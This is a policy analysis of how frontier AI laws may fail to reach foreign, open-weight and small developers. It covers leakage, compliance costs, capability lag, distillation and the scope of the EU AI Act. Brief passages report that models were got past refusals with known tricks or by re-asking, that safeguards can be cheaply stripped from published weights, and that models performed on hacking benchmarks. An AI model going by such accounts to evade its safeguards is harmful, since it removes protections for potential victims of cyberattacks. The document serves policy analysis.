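# Foreign and open-weight AI developers beyond the reach of frontier AI rules

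## Who frontier AI rules may fail to reach

A frontier mandate is a binding legal duty on developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. It may require a developer to assess a model's risks before release, publish a safety framework (a document on how the company limits those risks), admit an outside auditor, or report serious incidents to a government. The European Union's AI Act and a California statute that took effect in January 2026 both contain such duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The United States still relied on voluntary commitments at the federal level in late November 2026. Members of both parties had introduced bills with audit and incident-reporting provisions, but Congress had passed none, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

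Each of these laws leaves some developers out. A Chinese laboratory that sells access over the internet may escape duties that OpenAI or Anthropic must meet, and so may a start-up too small to fit the statutory definition. Developers who escape these duties keep more freedom over what they release and save money and time. A uniform mandate should remove that cost advantage.

### Why lawmakers want one rule for everyone

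The argument for binding all developers at once is that a developer that invests in safety loses ground to one that does not, even if both would prefer a market in which both invested. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies several burdens on a company that does safety work. It must spend money on testing and research, delay may end its lead, safety limits may weaken its product's performance, and it gives up revenue from products it decides not to build. Much of the benefit goes to other people. Customers can rarely judge how safe a model is, so they have little reason to pay more for a safer one, and people who never bought the product suffer part of the harm when it fails.

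Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, called this a collective-action problem. They listed conditions that make it easier to solve, including that a company loses little if it behaves well while its rivals do not, and that the rivals gain little by behaving badly. A mandate that binds every competitor helps with both, because no company can get ahead by skipping the required work. This reasoning depends on speed being valuable. Askell and her colleagues assumed that moving first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledged that late entrants to a market often do better.

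Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has loosened a safety commitment partly because other developers might not match it. Its policy on catastrophic risk used to commit the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the measures Anthropic will take regardless of its rivals from stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not adopt alone. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", though the company acknowledges that this has not happened yet. Competition was not its only motive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the old policy attached very costly safeguards to each capability threshold, which gave the company a reason not to declare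 that a model had crossed one.

Some people in the AI industry are now asking for mandatory rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed having qualified third parties test every model above a certain size and giving the government power to block a release. Fortune (2026) reported that employees of several AI labs asked in a July 2026 letter for a way to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

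The big American laboratories also have something to gain from warning of danger. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observed that their warnings come just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial edge. This motive does not refute their argument, but it is a good reason to measure the undercutting instead of taking their word for it. The same worry is also useful to people who want no mandate at all. OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will move AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this, partly on the ground that the lawlessness of Chinese AI is largely a myth.

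Competition may not always push safety down. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, mathematically modelled one AI provider and several firms that compete with products built on its system. In the model, competition generally led those firms to spend more on safety than would have maximised the industry's profit. The provider, however, could underinvest because it collected only part of the value its safety work created. A legal minimum raised safety spending, though a strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy considered only everyday failures, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and left out catastrophic risks, which are the main target of frontier mandates.

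### Leakage

Climate rules that bind only some competitors can shift emissions elsewhere. If one country puts a price on carbon, a steel or cement company can cut production there and expand where emissions cost nothing. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions abroad divided by the fall at home. A rate of 30% means that emissions abroad rise by three tonnes for every ten cut at home. Economists disagree about how much leakage happens. *Climate Cooperation and Spatial Industrial Relocation* (2026) cites a work titled *Why We Can't Confirm the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*.

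For AI, leakage means the share of activity lost by regulated developers that reappears with unregulated ones. A developer may move to a country with lighter rules, a danger that *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls "regulatory flight". A developer may also stay and move only its computation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that taxes on data centres could have this effect, and proposes coordinated adoption across jurisdictions as a remedy. Customers may move too, and AI differs from cement here because a business that buys AI over the internet can change supplier without anyone building a plant.

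A textbook model of competition gives a feel for the size of this last effect. Tsoy uses one in which each firm's output falls with its own unit cost and rises with its rivals' costs. Suppose there are m firms, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, measure how easily customers can replace one firm's product with another's. If a mandate raises the unit cost of one firm and leaves the others alone, Tsoy's formula for output implies:

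leakage = (m − 1)γ / (2 + (m − 2)γ)

With two firms and γ at 0.5, the rival picks up a quarter of the lost output. With ten firms and nearly identical products, rivals pick up 90%. The formula also reproduces the argument for a uniform rule, because when two firms sell nearly identical products, a firm that pays alone loses about twice the output it would lose if both paid. Tsoy wrote the formula for firms that buy AI, and here it is applied to the laboratories that sell it, so these figures illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates.

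Some of the business that regulated developers lose may disappear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that revenue American laboratories gave up in a US slowdown would not necessarily go to Chinese ones. An unregulated developer can therefore keep its whole cost advantage and still win few customers.

### Open weights and training computation

Whether a law covers a given developer often depends on how the developer releases its model and how much computation went into it.

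A model's weights are the numbers its developer sets during training that determine how it responds. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). A developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can monitor how people use the model and change or withdraw it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whatever its licence terms.

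"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weight". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that in science and software it means the code, data and methods are public too. Many AI models that companies call "open" leave out the training data or the full code. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges that for AI models "open source" mainly means open weights. The distinction matters legally because the EU gives some relief to models under a free and open licence. It matters less for safety. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited, and stress that a developer cannot recall published weights.

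Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs to produce a model's weights. A compute threshold is the amount above which a rule applies to the model or its developer. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one able to do a wide range of tasks) poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second would reach that threshold in under twelve days. A 2023 American executive order required reporting above 10^26 operations, until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

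A developer can stay below a training-compute threshold and still end up with a strong model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists four ways to do this, drawn from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller model (training it further on new data), reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, or using more computation each time the model answers. The last needs no extra training. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take 10^24 in a model that works through many attempts.

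### Five cases

A frontier AI mandate reaches a developer only if the law covers that developer and the authorities can make it comply. Of the developers most likely to escape, some are not covered, and others are covered but cannot be made to comply.

| Case | Who it is | Where the difficulty lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign service | A foreign company that runs its model on its own servers and sells access into the territory | The company may have no local office or assets for the authority to act against |
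| Foreign weights | A foreign company that publishes weights, which people in the territory download | There may be no sale, and copies survive any order to the publisher |
| Small domestic developer | A local open-weight developer below the law's size thresholds | The authority could reach it easily, but the law leaves it out |
| Modifier or host | A business that adapts or runs weights published by someone else | The business is within reach but did not train the model |
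| Absent developer | A developer with no office, assets or customers in the territory | The law has little claim on it and nothing to act against |

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act aims to put providers inside and outside the Union on the same footing, and requires those outside to appoint an authorised representative within it. These rules are harder to apply to models with published weights. Moonshot lets developers anywhere download Kimi K3, so a German manufacturer could run the model on its own machines without any contact with Moonshot.

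Lawmakers deliberately exclude small domestic developers from frontier AI rules. Even Anthropic, which wants third parties to oversee every relevant frontier developer, asks lawmakers to spare smaller companies unnecessary compliance work. Excluding small developers does little harm while they build weak models, but they can also modify someone else's strong model.

Many organizations already modify or host open models that others trained. AI Singapore worked with the Chinese company Alibaba to adapt Alibaba's open Qwen model to Southeast Asian languages. Amazon, Microsoft, and the smaller cloud companies Together AI and Fireworks host Chinese models for their customers, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Courts can reach these organizations, but it is unclear which duties make sense for one that did not train the model and may know little about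 how the developer trained it.

A developer that takes no customers inside the territory can still compete with regulated companies everywhere else. It also affects what lawmakers are willing to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a trade-off between advancing a country's own AI and adopting safety measures that could slow it, a trade-off that is sharper when other countries do not seem to adopt comparable measures.

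A company can move from one case to another. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. They distinguish three ways a firm can do this, which are leaving the law's scope, qualifying for an exemption, and moving into a less regulated category. In one of their precedents, seed producers responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to make plants with similar qualities that were technically not "genetically modified". Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the AI Act as of 2025, so their categories describe what firms could do.

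### The main developers in December 2026

Most of the capable open-weight models come from China (Hedlin, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, September 2026). They generally trail the best closed American models by some months and cost less to use. Seven developers matter most here.

- DeepSeek (China) had the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models, in the second week of November. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* put the week's total for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 59.2 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models process.
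- Moonshot AI (China) had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro by late November. People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, calls it the largest open-source model in the world by number of parameters.
- Zhipu (China), also known as Z.AI, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, according to Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.
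- Alibaba (China) sells its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max Preview, only by subscription and has announced no plan to publish the weights. Three months earlier it had promised to publish those of Qwen3.8-Max, as OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* recounts. The same company is therefore a foreign service for one model and a publisher of foreign weights for others.
- Xiaomi (China), better known for its phones, publishes the weights of its MiMo models.
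- Mistral (France) committed to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, according to reports that Özcan and colleagues cite from July 2025. For the EU it is a domestic developer.
- Meta (United States) offers Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that Hedlin gives as an example of one small enough for a personal device.

An official who wants to know whether a mandate leaves any of these companies with an advantage should first estimate how much an unregulated developer saves, because if the saving is small, the other questions matter little. The official should then check whether the AI Act and the American laws cover the developer, and what its own government or an international agreement already requires of it. If a law does cover the developer, the next questions are what an authority can do when the company has no local office, and what anyone can do about weights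 already in circulation. Where direct enforcement fails, governments can instead place duties on business users, cloud providers and chip suppliers. The last question is whether customers would switch to the unregulated developer, which determines how much its remaining advantage is worth.

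## Estimating how much an unregulated developer saves

An official has to estimate separately how much money an unregulated developer saves, how much time it saves, and how much more freedom it has over its products, because a rule that costs regulated developers almost nothing may still delay them by months.

### A formula for the money

Let F be the amount a regulated developer spends on compliance in a year however much it sells, including the salaries of the people who write its safety framework. Let Q be the number of units it sells that year, v the extra cost per unit of running safeguards (a filter that checks every request, for example), and r the cost per unit that the unregulated rival bears under its own country's rules. On each unit, the rival saves:

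saving = F / Q + v − r

For a Chinese laboratory, r is above zero because China has its own AI rules. F should include only spending that the mandate causes, so requiring a test that a company would have run anyway adds nothing to F. Anthropic's own policy, for example, already commits it to some safety measures whatever its rivals do.

The fixed cost F does not grow with each answer the developer sells, so it gives the developer little reason to raise prices in the short run, but it matters when the developer decides whether to stay in a market or build the next model. The developer pays v on every sale, and if it raises its price to cover v, it loses customers in the way Tsoy's model describes. A mandate that mostly requires documents should therefore drive away fewer customers than one that requires heavy filtering of every request, even if both cost the same in total.

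Suppose a developer with $10 billion of revenue spends $50 million a year on compliance, or half a cent per dollar of sales. Suppose also that safeguards add 2 cents per dollar, and that the rival's own rules cost it half a cent. The rival then saves 2 cents per dollar of sales. If it charges a thirtieth of the regulated developer's price, its discount is about 97%, and the compliance saving accounts for only about a fiftieth of that discount.

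The same $50 million would be a much heavier burden for a small company. Zhipu's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Spending $50 million on compliance would have used up 48% of that. A small developer outside the law can therefore save much more, relative to its size, than a large developer inside the law pays.

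### Published estimates of compliance costs

Hardly anyone has published a figure that could replace the illustrative $50 million. The only estimate of what a frontier law costs a developer seems to come from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used leading language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, roughly the work of one full-time employee. At an illustrative $300 an hour, the upper estimate is $843,000, less than 0.01% of $10 billion. To spend $50 million at that rate, the company would need about 80 people working full time.

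Asking chatbots to estimate compliance costs is a weak method. AEI tested it earlier in *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?*, prompting ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers at affected companies. The test used rules for which governments had published their own cost estimates, including new provisions of California's privacy law and a rule from the federal Bureau of Industry and Security. The models often came close to the official figures, though with higher costs in later years. But AEI also argues that official projections may be too optimistic and calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable", so matching the official figures is little evidence that the method works. New York has also narrowed the law since AEI made its estimate, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes.

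An estimate in hours also leaves out purchases, which may include computing for safety tests and the services of outside specialists. It doesn't count the revenue a developer loses while a finished model waits to be released. AEI's figure is therefore best read as a rough estimate of the paperwork.

The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier law, lists costs to the state rather than to developers. These are the expenses of a consortium that would plan a public computing cluster, possible costs to the University of California of running the cluster, and the Labor Commissioner's cost of enforcing whistleblower protections. No comparable figure appears to exist for Illinois's frontier law or for outside audits of frontier models, so any confident claim about the cost of an audit mandate is suspect.

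Listing the EU's duties is easier than estimating what they cost. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's client memorandum, explains that every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts some open-source models from the first two duties. A provider whose model poses systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, correct problems, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Providers must also track their training computation so they can notify the European Commission when they cross the systemic-risk threshold.

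Quinn Emanuel argues that compliance costs are rising significantly for models that exceed the threshold but are much smaller than the best-known ones, making them less competitive. It gives no amount, and a law firm that advises on compliance has some interest in describing the work as burdensome. The claim still fits the formula, because a smaller developer spreads F over fewer sales. The evaluations and security work are probably the most expensive items, but a careful developer would pay for part of them even without a law.

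### Why the cheap models are cheap

The price gap between Chinese open-weight models and leading American ones varies widely. A newsletter listed on *Open-weight models*, a page from the research group Epoch AI, described DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

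*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares pairs of models by the cost of completing the same hacking tasks. It uses tasks that both models in a pair solved every time and calculates the cost at each developer's advertised prices.

| Pair | Closed model, cost per task | Open-weight model, cost per task | Discount |
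| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $15.17 | $6.12 | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12.50 | $0.28 | 98% |

These prices may differ from the cost of the computing behind them. AISI did not run the open models on their developers' own services. The DeepSeek figure covers only tasks that the model could solve reliably. In a longer exercise, an attack on a simulated company network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that was not at the frontier of hacking ability.

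Compliance costs explain almost none of this price gap. If 0.5% of the $15.17 price went to compliance, that would be less than 8 cents of the roughly $9 gap with GLM-5.2. For compliance alone to explain why a competitor charges half as much, a developer with $10 billion of revenue would have to spend about $5 billion a year on it, 100 times the illustrative $50 million.

Another explanation for low prices is public and private money. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November 2026 that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees want Congress to support an American alternative, which gives them a reason to stress subsidies. Private investors also seem willing to wait for profits. CAISI put Zhipu's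 market value at $65 billion in July 2026, roughly 600 times its revenue for the previous year. A company with that much support can sell at thin margins or at a loss whether or not its rivals face a mandate.

Publishing the weights also holds prices down. Anyone with suitable hardware can run GLM-5.2 for the cost of the computing, and other companies can sell access to it, so Zhipu cannot charge much more than they do. Anthropic, by contrast, is the only company that sets the price of a Claude model. Zhipu's low prices may not last, because the House committees say new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

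Chinese developers also seem to spend much less on training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as many. The two models score almost the same (148.2 and 150.0) on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. However, Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and Moonshot released its model almost six months later, when better methods were available to everyone. Zhipu saved on training by reusing the base model of GLM-5.2 for GLM-5.3, which it trained further on longer and more varied tasks, as the company explained in CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*.

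### Distillation

American officials and companies attribute part of China's AI progress to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. This saves much of the cost of finding out which methods work and of paying experts to write examples. The developer still has to train a base model and pay for computing each time a customer uses the new model. Distillation lowers the cost of serving customers only if it lets a smaller model do the work of a larger one.

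The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American frontier models. If the investigators are right, this is the most serious evidence, because it concerns how developers obtained the data. The committees also consulted the American frontier developers, who have a commercial interest in the conclusions.

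Researchers at Graphistry, a company that evaluated GLM-5.2's security skills, separately suggested that the model may be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Zhipu did not respond when Axios asked for comment. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, less than eight weeks before Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Zhipu could have used GPT-5.5's answers in the last stages of training, but could hardly have built the model from the start with them. Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of copying when two companies train on much of the same public text. Zhipu attributes GLM-5.3's hacking skills to additional training in varied task environments, an explanation that neither confirms nor rules out distillation.

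Under a uniform mandate to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, a Chinese laboratory could still use distillation, training its model on an American model's answers, unless the mandate or another law forbade it. Treating the whole price gap as a regulatory advantage would therefore overstate how much of it lawmakers could remove by extending their rules to everyone.

*The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that the European Commission's guidelines do not count the computation used to train a stronger model toward the total for a model distilled from it. This gives a developer another way to keep a strong model below the Act's threshold for systemic risk and so avoid the most expensive duties.

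### How far behind the unregulated developers are

An unregulated developer that is months behind can use a rival's delay to catch up. To estimate how much a delay helps, an official needs to know the capability lag, which is the time one group of models takes to match the performance of the leading models.

Epoch AI measured the lag of open-weight models in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest index score and found the latest date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. The lag was the time between the two dates. To allow for uncertainty, they resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag over the whole period was four months.

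The 5% rule favours open models, because a model that is probably somewhat worse can still pass. When Epoch required the open model to score higher, the average gap rose to six months. Epoch also warned that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Open models may do worse on private benchmarks because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones.

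AISI tested only hacking ability. It gave each model 70 tasks ranging from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each, and also let models attack simulated company networks. The main network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two releases. CAISI instead combines results from many benchmarks, some of them private, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. Using similar methods, CAISI (2026) found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro than for GLM-5.2.

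The newest of these measurements is from October, when Epoch researchers applied the index to hacking alone (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Best available each day | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General capability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
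| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests accounts for much of the spread. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and GPT-5.5 at 81%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A model's training data may include public problems but cannot include private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

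Some measurements may instead overstate the gap. The newsletter Interconnects objects that CAISI and Epoch test programming with a very simple set-up, while developers train their models to work inside fuller tools such as Claude Code. By its account, the gap on Epoch's index has stayed between three and seven months since R1 appeared. The LessWrong analysis adds that, to keep their questions private, testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers, which may serve weaker versions. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

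In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model from Moonshot. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten tries. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

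Zhipu's GLM-5.3 seems to have come closer on some hacking tasks. Zhipu reported that it scored 54% on ExploitBench, the same Chrome test, against 78% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but nobody had independently verified those results when CNA reported them. CAISI had measured the earlier Mythos Preview at 57%. The similar scores are consistent with a September finding, which the House committees attribute to an unnamed American developer, that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview appeared in April, so the lag on this skill may be four or five months. The committees concluded that nobody should assume a six-month American lead in cybersecurity any longer, but Epoch's broader index of hacking skills still puts the lead at six to seven months.

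### What a three-month delay would cost

Suppose a rule requires a developer to wait three months after finishing a model so that outside testers can examine it. The EU duties that Quinn Emanuel lists include no fixed waiting period, but Amodei's proposal for tests before release could create one in practice. If the developer is four months ahead of the best unregulated model and the unregulated developer does not wait, the lead falls to one month. The regulated company then has a quarter as much time as the only seller of that level of performance.

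Several things can change that result, and a small formula keeps track of them. Let L be the lead in months before the mandate, E the extra months that the mandate adds, and d any extra delay that the follower faces under its own rules. Let φ, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of the leader's delay that the follower also suffers because it needs the leader's released model to make progress. The remaining lead is:

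remaining lead = L − (1 − φ)E + d

With L at 4, E at 3 and the other two at zero, the lead falls to one month. But E includes only the months the mandate adds. If the developer already spends two months on its own tests, and outside testers can work during those months, E is 1 and the lead falls only to three months.

Distillation raises φ because a laboratory cannot train on an American model's answers until the model is released, so a late release delays the laboratory too. The leader keeps its whole four-month lead if φ is 1, and two and a half months of it if φ is 0.5. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, as alleged, one argument against a mandated delay is weaker, because the more they rely on it, the less a delay helps them. This does not apply to a laboratory that progresses through its own research.

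The follower may also delay its release. Zhipu said in August that its safety work on GLM-5.3 would delay the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This delay was voluntary, so Zhipu could skip it next time. If a law made every Chinese release wait two weeks longer, the American lead in the first example would rise from one month to a month and a half.

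The starting lead matters most. CAISI puts DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier, so a three-month delay would leave a lead of five months. The official should therefore use the lag on the tasks that customers pay for, which may differ from the lag on hacking.

Delays before release do not accumulate across models if the developer can train the next model while testers examine the last one. A three-month delay therefore cuts a four-month lead to one month, and the lead stays there. A mandate that stopped training for three months each time would be much harsher, because two such pauses would erase the four-month lead if rivals kept working. A waiting period also applies only to customers, so the developer could keep using the finished model inside the company, perhaps to write code for its successor, unless the law restricted that too.

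### Refusals and withheld features

A developer can also attract customers by offering what regulated companies will not. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its training. But it refused none of ten tasks that had no obviously criminal purpose and asked it to develop a working exploit step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. AISI saw similar behavior in DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a hacking task and then did it when testers asked again.

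CAISI tested the American models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off to reduce refusals. Ordinary customers do not get that version. Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organisations, and OpenAI requires organisations to register before using its most capable models for security work. Zhipu set only temporary limits before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The company had said it would reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but it has little control over what people do with a model they have downloaded. The House committees estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from the weights for a few thousand dollars of computing.

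Some customers have good reasons to want fewer refusals. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A security firm testing its clients' software may prefer a model that won't refuse partway through. Companies also choose open-weight models for reasons unrelated to refusals. AISI notes that they can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a particular task, and rely on a version that its developer cannot change or withdraw.

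Most of this freedom would exist without a frontier mandate. The AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, but OpenAI and Anthropic designed their registration schemes themselves. If both would restrict hacking tools anyway, Zhipu's willingness to publish them is an advantage over any cautious company, regulated or not. A mandate adds to that advantage only when it stops a company from selling something it otherwise would.

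The clearest cases of withheld features come from Europe and involve ordinary products. The AI Act covers some providers outside the EU whose output people use inside it, even if they never meant to sell there. Slaughter and May expects that some providers may delay features or keep whole products out of Europe. Providers could serve Europeans a separate version, but running a different model for each region often takes too much computing. A provider might instead apply the EU's requirements to customers everywhere, which would spread the cost of the rule to markets that never adopted it.

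The EU's rule on marking AI-generated content could give unregulated developers an advantage beyond lower costs. Under the accompanying code of practice, most content needs both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Metadata is lost when someone copies plain text, so companies such as Anthropic hide the mark in the model's choice of words. Some users object that this alters what the model writes. The Commission has exempted texts of up to 200 tokens. A provider beyond the authorities' reach could sell unmarked text, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine could skip the watermarking step. For a company that sells writing tools, offering unmarked text may win more customers than the 2 cents on the dollar that the unregulated rival saves in the illustrative example.

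## Checking whether the EU AI Act covers a foreign or open-weight model

An unregulated developer keeps its savings in Europe only if the AI Act does not apply to it or the authorities cannot make it comply. An official can check whether the Act applies by working through its definitions in order. The main document besides the Act is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes.

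### Where the provider is

Under Article 2, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A Chinese laboratory with no office or server in Europe therefore has the same duties as Mistral if it places a similar model on that market. EU lawmakers amended other parts of the article in 2026 but did not change this rule.

Article 2 reaches further for AI systems than for models, because it also covers foreign providers of systems whose output people use in the EU. AI systems are finished products such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool. Slaughter and May gives the example of a single AI-generated item made in the United States, India or China and shared on social media in Europe. The Commission's transparency guidelines accept, however, that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not trigger the duties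 by itself. The output rule does not mention models, so a laboratory does not take on a model provider's duties merely because a European reads text that its model produced.

Article 2 also covers importers and distributors of AI systems, but not importers of models. If a foreign laboratory ignores its duties, no European importer is responsible for the model itself in the laboratory's place.

The Act does not apply to models developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research. Yew and colleagues warn that companies could present commercial work as research to escape their duties. The word "sole" makes that difficult for a laboratory that also sells access to the model.

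### Placing a model on the market

Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time. Making it available means supplying it for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge.

According to the European Commission, a developer places a model on the market when, for example, it offers the model through an application programming interface (API, a connection that lets customers' software send requests to the model), a cloud service, a mobile app or a physical copy. Uploading the weights to a public repository for direct download also counts, so a free upload to a site such as Hugging Face can bring a company in Hangzhou under the Act. In that case, the Commission treats the developer as the provider, not the company that runs the repository.

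Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) finds these examples useful but not sufficient, since each case still needs its own assessment. One source of doubt is the meaning of "commercial activity". A laboratory that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service is probably acting commercially, but a university group that publishes a model with its research paper may not be. The Commission seems to accept this, because it raised its size criterion for general-purpose models after deciding that models trained by academic groups and non-profits purely for research were not representative of those the Act should cover.

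A company can also place a model on the market without giving anyone else access to it. The Commission's examples include a company that uses a model only internally, if its service to customers depends on that use or the use affects the rights of people in the EU. This makes some of the workarounds that Yew and colleagues describe less attractive. In one, a company runs its AI abroad and has a person there read the output and make the decision that reaches Europe, so the company can argue that no AI output reached Europe. In another, ordinary software abroad combines several AI outputs into one label before sending it to European users. Either arrangement might keep the AI system outside the Act, but the company could still have placed the underlying model on the market.

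### What a provider must do

The duties start once a model is general-purpose. The Commission's working test is that the model used more than 10^23 operations in training and can generate text or speech, or create images or video from text. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations, but a model below the threshold may be if it can do a wide range of tasks.

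Article 53 gives every provider four basic duties. Article 54 requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative before it places the model on the market, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The open-source exemption removes some of these duties.

| Duty | Below 10^25 operations, not exempt | Below 10^25 operations, exempt as open source | Systemic risk, open or closed |
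| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adopt a policy to comply with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
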